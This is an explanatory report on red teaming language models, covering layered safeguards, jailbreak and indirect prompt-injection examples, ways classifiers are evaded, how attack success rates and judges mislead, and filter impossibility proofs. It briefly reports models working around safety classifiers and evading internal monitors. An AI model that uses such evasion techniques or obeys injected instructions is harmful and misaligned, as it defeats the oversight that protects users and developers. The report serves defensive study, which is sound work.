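# Red teaming of AI models and the gap between claimed and tested safeguards

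## What red teaming is and how it differs from guardrails

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The red team may be people or other AI models that produce attacks in bulk. They try to get the model to do things its developer has tried to prevent, such as helping with a cyberattack or giving away private data, and they record what worked.

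A safeguard is any measure against misuse or harmful behaviour. A guardrail is a safeguard that works automatically while people use the system, such as a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests or a filter that blocks them. Developers tend to mention guardrails and red teaming together, but a red team's job is to find out how much misuse and harmful behaviour the guardrails stop.

The usual American definition is in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes artificial intelligence red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. The White House used the same wording in its 2023 executive order on AI. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out that this definition leaves open which flaws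 count, who should do the attacking and with what resources, and what should happen to the findings. They examined six real exercises and found no agreement on any of these questions. In their view, offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater".

### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming takes its vocabulary from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) instead derives it from the standard symbols on military maps. The term "red team" itself dates from the Cold War. In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team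 played the United States.

Computer security adopted the idea. By the 1970s US agencies and their contractors were assembling "tiger teams" of experts to break into their own machines, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to assess classified systems. Security professionals still distinguish a red team from a penetration test, which the defenders know about in advance. A red team imitates a real adversary, often without warning, so the exercise also tests whether the defenders notice the attack.

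When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Majumdar and colleagues think part of the practice was lost when AI adopted it. Red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it, but most AI red teams attack a model that already exists. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from a Georgetown University research centre, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people now use the term for every kind of AI testing when it should name a single phase of a broader process. This report uses the narrow sense, which is the useful one for judging safeguards. Red teaming here means authorised, structured attempts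 to make an AI system fail, so that people can measure the failures and fix them.

### One request, several layers

Developers usually combine several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to get past them all, an approach called defence in depth. According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the major AI companies and safety researchers have increasingly converged on it. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring among the layers around its Claude Fable 5 model.

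Suppose a hardware chain's website has an assistant built on a model from a large developer, and a visitor asks it how to get through a neighbour's locked front door without a key.

In many systems the request first reaches an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores the request and blocks it if the score is too high. The classifier runs before the main model writes anything, but it can only evaluate the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers invited by Anthropic scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text and had the model reassemble them. Much simpler changes also work. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) phrased each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, without changing its aim. Llama Guard 3,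 a widely used classifier, flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones.

If the request gets through, the model receives it together with the system prompt, which the shop has written in advance. The prompt might tell the model to stick to tools and repairs and to give no advice on entering other people's property. However specific these rules are, they are only text placed before the visitor's text. NIST (2025) explains in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel, so a visitor's text can override the shop's. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that an added instruction protects only while the model keeps following it, and that an attacker can revise the request until the model stops following the instruction. It therefore has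 the model re-read its own answer afterwards, in a fresh context that contains only that answer.

The model may also refuse because its developer trained it to. It has access to the whole conversation, so it can in principle tell a locked-out homeowner from a burglar. NIST describes two ways this training fails. A request may be unlike the examples in the safety training but still intelligible to the model, as can happen with a less common language. A request may also bring the training to refuse into conflict with the training to follow instructions. Wording matters a great deal in this layer as well. Gemma-4-31B-IT, the main model in Karne's experiment, answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt form and 340 in their indirect form, counting a request as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries. For 297 of the 344 requests that went from refused to answered as the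 wording softened, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful as a reply to the original request.

An output classifier then checks the answer. It can catch what the earlier layers missed, since instructions for opening a door are recognizable however the visitor asked for them. It fails when the answer can't be understood without the question. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to swap the names of sensitive chemicals for harmless words, which left an output-only classifier with nothing to flag. They replaced Anthropic's input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer as the model writes it, taking the question into account.

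Later monitoring reviews the records of many conversations. It might show that one account has asked about forty different front doors, which no single exchange would reveal, but by then the person asking has the answers. Some monitoring runs live, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has added monitoring to its GPT-6 Astra model that can stop suspect activity. Monitoring can also cover the model's own conduct. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that internal monitoring had caught rare cases of its Mythos 5.1 model working around safety classifiers. But in OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to.

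The protection that layers give together depends on how much their misses overlap. Three layers that each missed one harmful request in ten would together let through one in a thousand if their misses were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same requests. Karne's results suggest that misses do overlap. All seven monitors in the main experiment caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused anyway than of the requests it answered. The best monitor let through 153 of the 344 requests that the model answered only when the wording was softened. All seven combined, with the same allowance for false alarms as a single monitor, let through 184. However, all seven worked from the request, so the experiment does not show that a classifier reading the answers would have the same weakness.

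Added layers can also cause over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests such as the locked-out homeowner's. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a prompt that primed the model to refuse left 39 of 100 harmless requests unanswered, compared with 8 for the model with no added defence. Developers sometimes accept over-refusal knowingly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably innocent cybersecurity requests that the company's classifiers block in case one is dangerous. Developers can also revise such choices. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced by about 85% how often biology questions sent users to a less capable model.

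### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and training-data extraction

Most of the attacks that matter for language models fall under three headings, and they differ in who attacks and who gets hurt.

In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, suppose an AI homework tutor may give hints but no final answers. A pupil asks it to write a scene in which a teacher reads out the answer key, and the scene it writes contains the answers. The pupil is the attacker here, and the harm falls on the school, which wanted the pupil to learn. With a more dangerous request, the victims would be outsiders, such as the people whose computers the user goes on to attack. Most jailbreaks are narrow, but a universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in some domain. Each study sets its own threshold for "most".

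In prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, who hides instructions in material the AI system reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare three restaurants, and one restaurant's web page contains a hidden line telling any AI system to rank it first. The assistant follows the restaurant's instruction, and the user gets bad advice. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and uses "direct" for users who type in instructions to override the developer's. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind. NIST compares the underlying flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone slips database commands into what should be ordinary data. The same trick could do more harm if the assistant had access to someone's email, by making it forward private messages to a stranger.

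Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text that it memorised in training. For example, someone might type the first line of an old gardening-club newsletter, and the model continues it word for word, including the treasurer's phone number. The attacker is again a user, but the person harmed is the treasurer, who may never have used the system. NIST notes that attackers can usually extract more if they already know more of the original. The layers in the hardware shop example might well let this through, since a classifier designed to detect burglary advice isn't designed to detect phone numbers.

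### Who is attacking, and with what access

A test result means little without a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much they can spend. A safeguard that is adequate against a teenager with a free account can be useless against an intelligence agency with a copy of the model.

Access makes the largest technical difference. With full access to the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, an attacker can calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the model towards a forbidden answer, and use the results to guide a search for a prompt that works. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Security researchers call an attack with full knowledge of the system "white-box". Anyone can obtain this access to models whose developers publish the weights.

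An attacker with scores only cannot see inside the model, but receives numbers with each response, such as the probability of each possible word. The attacker can use these numbers to test changes to the input and keep the ones that help. An attacker with text only sees what an ordinary customer sees, an answer or a refusal, and learns much less from each failure. NIST classifies both as "black-box" attacks and uses "gray-box" for attacks with partial knowledge of the model. Attackers with text only can still use attacks developed on a model with public weights, because these can carry over to closed models.

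Testers sometimes take more access than any likely attacker would have, to learn about the worst case. Giving a red team less access or time than the real adversary has is riskier, because it makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. For this reason, Feffer and colleagues ask in their checklist for red-teaming exercises whether the testers' resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary".

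### Blocking, measuring and the loop between them

A guardrail acts on requests as they arrive, while a red team searches for harmful requests that the guardrail would let through. To that extent, it is fair to call guardrails passive and red teaming active, as people often do. A guardrail's logs show how many requests it blocked, but they don't identify the harmful requests it mistook for harmless ones, so the logs alone can't show what share got through. Red teaming doesn't protect anyone by itself, because a classifier remains just as weak until the developer uses the findings to fix it.

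In practice, red teaming and guardrails overlap. Monitoring turns up attacks that no red team thought of, and developers can train guardrails on the attacks that red teams find. A loop of attacking, recording, fixing and retesting connects the two. The record has to cover the exact version of the model and the safeguards switched on at the time, or nobody can repeat the attack later. The fix may be new training, a better classifier or tighter access. The retest should include the original attack, new attempts to get around the fix, and harmless requests, because a classifier that blocks everything would pass the first two tests. Majumdar and colleagues write that without such a loop, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise".

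Cunningham and colleagues show the loop going round several times:

- Red teamers attacked an older Anthropic system, with separate input and output classifiers, and found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. "Serious" meant an attack that answered more than five of eight dangerous test questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.
- The company switched to the exchange classifier. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, about half the earlier rate, although a count of two is thin evidence for any rate. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.
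- To save money, the engineers had a cheap classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The rate of serious weaknesses stayed about the same, and no participant in the company's bounty programme found an attack that answered all eight questions in full detail. Experts working outside the programme, with automated tools and a good deal of effort, did find universal jailbreaks.
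- A further version added detectors that read the model's internal activity. In a campaign of more than 1,700 hours, no tester got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's.

The experts' success against the cheaper system is the most instructive of the four results. If the company had stopped at the bounty programme, it could truthfully have reported that no one had found a universal jailbreak.

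A retest can also be narrow, covering only one technique. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which led to a brief suspension of the model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless coding requests than the old classifier.

### Claimed and tested safeguards

A safeguard can perform worse under testing than its developer claims, even when nobody has lied. In an invented example, a company announces that its assistant blocks 99% of harmful requests. Its staff took 1,000 harmful requests from a public list, sent each one once, and counted 990 refusals. This is a static test, because the set of attacks is fixed and does not change in response to the defence. An outside team then picks 20 goals from the same list and has a week to pursue them with text-only access. The team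 rewrites each request after every refusal, which makes its attack adaptive, and gets a usable answer for 12 of the 20 goals.

Both numbers are correct. The company's is a share of requests and describes an attacker who asks once and gives up, while the outside team's is a share of goals and describes one who keeps trying. Both depend on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The "99%" misleads readers who apply it to the persistent attacker.

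A claimed safeguard is a protection that the developer says exists, while a tested one has faced an attacker whose access, effort and results are on record. The test is evidence only against attackers with roughly that much access and effort. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit, and that they describe a model at one moment, before new attacks are invented. Developers sometimes make the same point about their own work. When OpenAI updated the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it expanded on the limits of its tests and noted that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

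## What an attack success rate can and cannot show

Most red-teaming results are reported as an attack success rate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines this as the share of test inputs that draw a jailbroken response. The rate is hard to dispute as a record of one test session, but people also use it to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new filter works. Those arguments depend on how many tries the attacker had, what the attacker asked for and who decided that an answer was harmful.

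### One try or many

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published rates are the share of goals met, rather than the share of attacks that worked. A goal is one harmful request on the test list. A study may give the attacker one attempt at each goal, or it may allow k attempts and count the goal as met if any of them works, which gives a "best of k" rate.

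A success rate measured with one attempt per goal can be much lower than the chance that an attacker succeeds after repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a study with one attempt per goal will report a rate of about 1%. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 392 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98%.

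Huang and colleagues tested an attack that has the model answer the same request many times, varying how randomly it picks its words. They reported that the attack met 89% of goals against a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters that weakens refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had 392 answers per goal to choose from, while GCG had one. They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

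A comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues reported that Llama 2 7B answered 31% of the test requests when asked once with no jailbreak, and 88% with the best jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same requests to the model without a jailbreak, up to 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got answers to 83%. The two teams used different judges, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but repeating the requests achieved most of what the best jailbreak did.

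An average success rate also hides how the chances of success vary between goals. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 goals. Against the first, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever the goal. Against the second, every attempt succeeds on one goal and fails on the other 99. Both have an average success rate of 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each goal, an attacker would have achieved about 63 goals against the first model and only one against the second.

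*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a forecasting method. The method fits a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) to the results of repeated attempts at each goal, to estimate how the success chances are spread over the goals. It then calculates how the rate should grow with more attempts. For large N, the share of goals still unmet after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(-α), where α depends on how many goals have success chances close to zero. If α is 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of unmet goals to about 40% of its previous value, so a success rate of 50% after 100 attempts becomes about 80% after 1,000. In the paper's experiments, predictions of the rate after 1,000 attempts, based on 100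 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A table of single-attempt rates would therefore rank the two in the wrong order for anyone concerned about attackers who try many times.

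### What a run of failures proves

Developers would most like to report that no attack succeeded. Such a result can be used to calculate an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 failures the limit is about 0.3%, because if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%.

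An upper limit of 0.3% on the attack success rate is still compatible with 3,000 successes in a million attempts. To lower the limit to one in a million, a red team would need about three million attempts without a success.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Red teamers often send many versions of the same idea, and if the idea is bad, all the versions fail together. In the extreme case, 1,000 attempts made up of 50 copies each of 20 ideas count as only 20 attempts, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 14%. Readers can't tell which limit applies if a report gives the number of attempts but not how varied they were.

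More seriously, both the 0.3% and the 63% apply only to further attempts of the kind already tried. If someone invents a new technique next month, the 1,000 failures are no evidence of how likely it is to work. The failed attempts in Anthropic's bounty programme, for example, were little evidence of how likely the outside experts were to succeed with their automated tools. The chance per attempt may also rise as the attacker learns from refusals, or drop to zero when the developer closes the account.

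### From small tests to large deployments

Even if users behave exactly like the testers, there are far more of them, so they may encounter failures too rare to appear in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper largely from Anthropic. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. They call this chance the query's "elicitation probability". It can be measured even when the test produces no harmful answers, for instance by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful sentence.

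Jones and colleagues base their forecast on the worst queries in the small test. They convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. If the extreme scores follow a pattern common in the statistics of rare events, the highest score expected among n queries rises linearly with the logarithm of n. They fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to larger n.

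The forecasting method was tested on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When it used 900 queries to predict the risk of the worst query among 90,000, its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, while a simpler method based on the average query did so 72% of the time.

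Jones and colleagues also calculated the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment is harmful. It is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the chance that one query draws a harmful answer. The result can be high even when every p is low. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is again about 63%.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller check, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a telling keyword. In that check, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. A larger limitation is that test and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and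 their longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas deployed models handle billions of queries a day. The method is therefore better suited to predicting accidents and casual misuse than the results of a determined attack.

### Which requests are on the list

A success rate is an average over a list of requests, and the lists vary in quality. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks using 160 "harmful" requests. In the category of political activities, they reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they treated as failures to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues later reviewed the requests and found one that asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other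 seven were borderline. Many of the successes counted in this category may have been the models answering acceptable questions.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found similar problems in other lists. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests, 24 asked for instructions for making a bomb, so a model with that one weakness would fail many times. Another list included a question about whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" without giving any symptoms. Souly and colleagues compiled 313 requests that were specific, answerable and refused by the leading models of the time. They calculated that with this many requests, a score between 0 and 1 is accurate to within about 0.05 at 90% confidence in the worst case. That margin accounts for chance in which requests were selected, but not for the omission of harms that a particular company should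 worry about. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a bank's chatbot, for instance, needs probes about banking and finance.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Early studies often used a program that searched each answer for refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if it found none. This method also counted nonsense and enthusiastic replies with no useful content as successes. One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into a little-used language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they got answers that were mostly empty or incoherent.

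To measure the error, the researchers then had paid labellers score 1,361 answers for how far the model had been jailbroken, and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The refusal-phrase method overestimated the human score by 0.48 on average. The StrongREJECT judge, a language model with a scoring guide, was off by 0.01 on average. It gives zero for a refusal and otherwise averages two marks, for how specific and how convincing the answer is.

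The rates are inflated partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave them to a model with its safety training removed, so there were no refusals to overcome. They also tested the jailbreaks on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. An attacker who needs competent help may therefore gain little from such jailbreaks.

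Better automated judges still make many errors. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, ran several attacks on four open models, used the StrongREJECT judge to select answers it considered harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People agreed that the answer was harmful in 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Combining judges didn't help much, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

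The coin-flip result comes from answers that one judge had already counted as successes. This left out plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, so the same judges would do much better on a full set of answers. Unlike StrongREJECT, the human labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail. But the filtered sample is the relevant one for a best-of-k attack, which continues until the judge calls an answer a success. If a judge mistakes one harmless answer in 100 for a harmful one, and its mistakes are independent, it would credit an attack with 98% of its goals after 392 tries at each, even if the model never complied.

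Something like this appears to happen in practice. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate used massive resampling. It dropped to last place when they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that were correct. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each goal before counting that goal as met.

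### When two rates can be compared

The choices described so far can by themselves lead competent researchers to publish very different attack success rates for the same model. In the following invented example, a model gives a useful harmful answer to 2% of attempts on any harmful goal, and the judge recognises every such answer.

| How the study counts | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt per goal, no judging errors | 2% |
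| The same, but one "goal" in five is a harmless question that the model always answers | 22% |
| Best of 25 attempts, only harmful goals, no judging errors | 40% |
| Best of 25 attempts, only harmful goals, with a judge that flags 2% of harmless answers | 64% |

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, "conceptual coherence", requires the two rates to estimate comparable quantities. Comparing a rate based on the best of 25 attempts with one based on a single attempt fails this condition, even if both teams measured perfectly. The second, "measurement validity", requires that the requests are harmful by the study's own definition and that the judge applies that definition accurately.

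Using the same judge for both models is not enough to meet the second condition. On average, the reported rate equals the true success rate times the share of successes the judge recognises, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly flags as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of answers from each. For the first model, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the reported rate is 46%. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe, but the whole difference comes from the judge's errors. Uneven judging also occurs in practice. For example, Claude 2.1 tended to give safe answers in a way that two judges often misread as harmful.

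They recommend that researchers state what they are measuring, check that complying with each request would break the policy in question, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. They also found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code, so readers can't tell whether those rates are comparable.

### What an attack costs

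A defence that eventually fails may still be worth having if it makes the attacker work hard enough. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its "work factor". *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks two models to write a defamatory article. One model complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both.

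Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic calculations. They count the operations used to run the target model, to search for or rewrite prompts, and to judge the answers. They then plot the success rate against this total and note how much computation an attack needs to reach 50%. Against an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, three attacks all reached 100% within ten steps. Ready-made prompt templates needed about 9 trillion operations to reach 50%, and GCG needed about 59 trillion.

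The cost figures show differences that the success rates do not. Templates met 99% of goals against the smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family and 94% against one about 15 times larger, but the cost of getting halfway was nearly three times as high for the larger model. Extra safety training for another model, Qwen3-4B, somewhat raised the cost of attacking it with templates but made it easier to attack with GCG, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The authors think the training covered attacks in ordinary language, while GCG finds strings unlike anything in the training data. The cost of attacking the extra-trained model also varied about fivefold between types of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

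Computation is an imperfect measure of effort. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, but most of that increase would follow from the model's size alone, since every step of the attack involves running the model. A customer attacking through a website doesn't pay for the target's computation directly. The measure also leaves out the hours a person spends devising an attack and the risk of losing an account. Reusing an attack developed on a small open model reduces the computation needed, though in one such test the reused strings met only 15% of goals against a larger model. The experiments covered only open models of up to 8 billion parameters and no attacks designed around a particular defence, so they provide little evidence of how much effort it would take to break a leading commercial system. Reporting effort alongside success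 is still a clear improvement, whether effort is measured in operations, hours or dollars.

### Why no filter can be perfect

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments that filters must fail in principle, however good the engineering.

Glukhov and colleagues first argue that no filter can sort all the code a model might write into harmful and harmless. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. They accept that the theorem strictly applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but note that checking what real programs do is also hard, as decades of work on virus detection have shown.

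Another argument concerns secret codes. A harmful text that a model has translated into code is just as harmful to someone who can decode it. A filter that sees only the output and doesn't know the code can't rule out that an innocent-looking sentence stands for a forbidden one. If any reversible code might be in use, the filter can be consistent only by blocking everything or allowing everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply the code reliably, which the models of 2023 often couldn't do without extra tools. It also assumes that the filter sees only the output, so the proof doesn't apply to Anthropic's exchange classifier, though the other two arguments do.

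A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time will find nothing to block. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, which is the hard part of some dangerous projects. Monitoring across conversations also makes this approach riskier for the user.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) base their argument on time-lock puzzles from cryptography, which are quick to set but take a long, known amount of computing time to solve, even with extra computers. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and hides it in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve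 it, and Ball and colleagues prove that it can't even tell the prompt from an innocent one. Developers want filters that use much less computation than the model, because otherwise they could use the filter's own model in place of the one they don't trust.

The proof depends on strong assumptions: time-lock puzzles must be as hard as cryptographers believe, and the filter must have no access to the model's internal workings. Above all, the proof only establishes that *some* model can be attacked in this way, and the model it constructs is built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. Their further proofs, for filters that can run much longer, require the attacker to share a secret key with the model or use the model's public key. Their result on output filters also relies on a specially built model and a standard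 of harm constructed for the purpose.

Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical oddity. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorems, but it isn't evidence that today's models behave like the constructed one. The theorems do show that a developer with only external filters can't prove that those filters will stop every harmful request to every possible model. The proofs don't cover detectors that read a model's internal activity, like Anthropic's.

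Neither paper estimates how often a real filter fails or how difficult a successful attack is, the two quantities that matter most in practice. The theorems don't guarantee that developers can always make attacks difficult, since the hidden prompts in Ball and colleagues' construction are easy to write, but they don't rule it out for actual models either. Glukhov and colleagues accept that trained filters make attacks harder, and they recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring. Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly think defenders should aim to make attacks hard enough that realistic attackers give up.

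### False alarms when attacks are rare

The usual way to make attacks harder is to have a classifier block more requests, but this also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users. How much this affects those users depends on how rare harmful requests are.

If a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, most of its flags will still be wrong on a service where one request in 100,000 is harmful. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

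Catching the one harmful request the classifier missed would barely change this ratio, so improving it substantially would require fewer false alarms. For half its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless requests, a thousandth of its current rate.

Laboratory tests can easily hide the problem. If half the requests in a test set are harmful, 99 out of 100 of the same classifier's flags are correct. The real service would match that figure only if half its requests were attacks. A published precision therefore means little without the proportion of harmful requests in the test set, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is usually more informative.

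Developers can reduce the trade-off by sending flagged requests to a second check instead of refusing them. If another classifier with the same error rates examined the 100,000 flagged requests, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would flag 98 of the harmful requests and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. About one in 11 of the requests flagged twice would then be harmful, and the number of wrongly blocked requests would fall from 100,000 to 1,000. In practice, two classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same requests, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, so the real gain is smaller.

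## Human testers: expert teams, crowds and public competitions

People still devise many of the attacks used to test models, especially when a model can do something new that nobody has written a test for yet. Developers bring in specialists, pay crowds of ordinary workers, or offer prizes to anyone who can break the system.

OpenAI and Microsoft have both described their red-teaming methods at length. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's in-house red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. People who run the programmes wrote both papers, so the papers are better evidence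 of how the work is organised than of how much it achieves.

### Planning a campaign

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams first choose which real-world harms to test for, then work backwards to the attacks that might cause them. The possible harms depend on what the model can do and where people will use it. A model poses much less risk when it helps with creative writing than when it summarises patient records, and a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need weapons testing. If a developer wants to know before release how much a coding assistant would help criminals break into computer networks, the team might test for data theft and sabotage, and leave medical advice for another campaign.

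Planners then define the threat model. Ahmad and colleagues want them to ask of each area, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Microsoft's template has entries for the system, the person whose behaviour the testers imitate, the methods, the weakness and the resulting damage. The person need not be hostile. Microsoft's testers have posed as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who expressed an intention to self-harm, to see how chatbots responded. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it than when an attacker has worked to get it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. For the coding assistant, the main worry might be a criminal with a paid account and little programming skill.

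The team also has to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, or two reviewers may disagree about whether the same conversation contains one. This is difficult in computer security because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A port scanner, which finds the open connections on a network, is as useful to the person closing them as to an intruder. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers and governments, deals with the problem. Its graders first score the request without reading the answer, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent request look malicious and a harmless answer makes a malicious request look innocent. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working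 code brings the user closer than an explanation of the attack does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only needs a target.

The harms on the list largely determine whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it put more weight on knowledge of misinformation and bias. The coding assistant needs people who can break into networks, and probably some who defend them, because defenders will notice when the model refuses a reasonable request.

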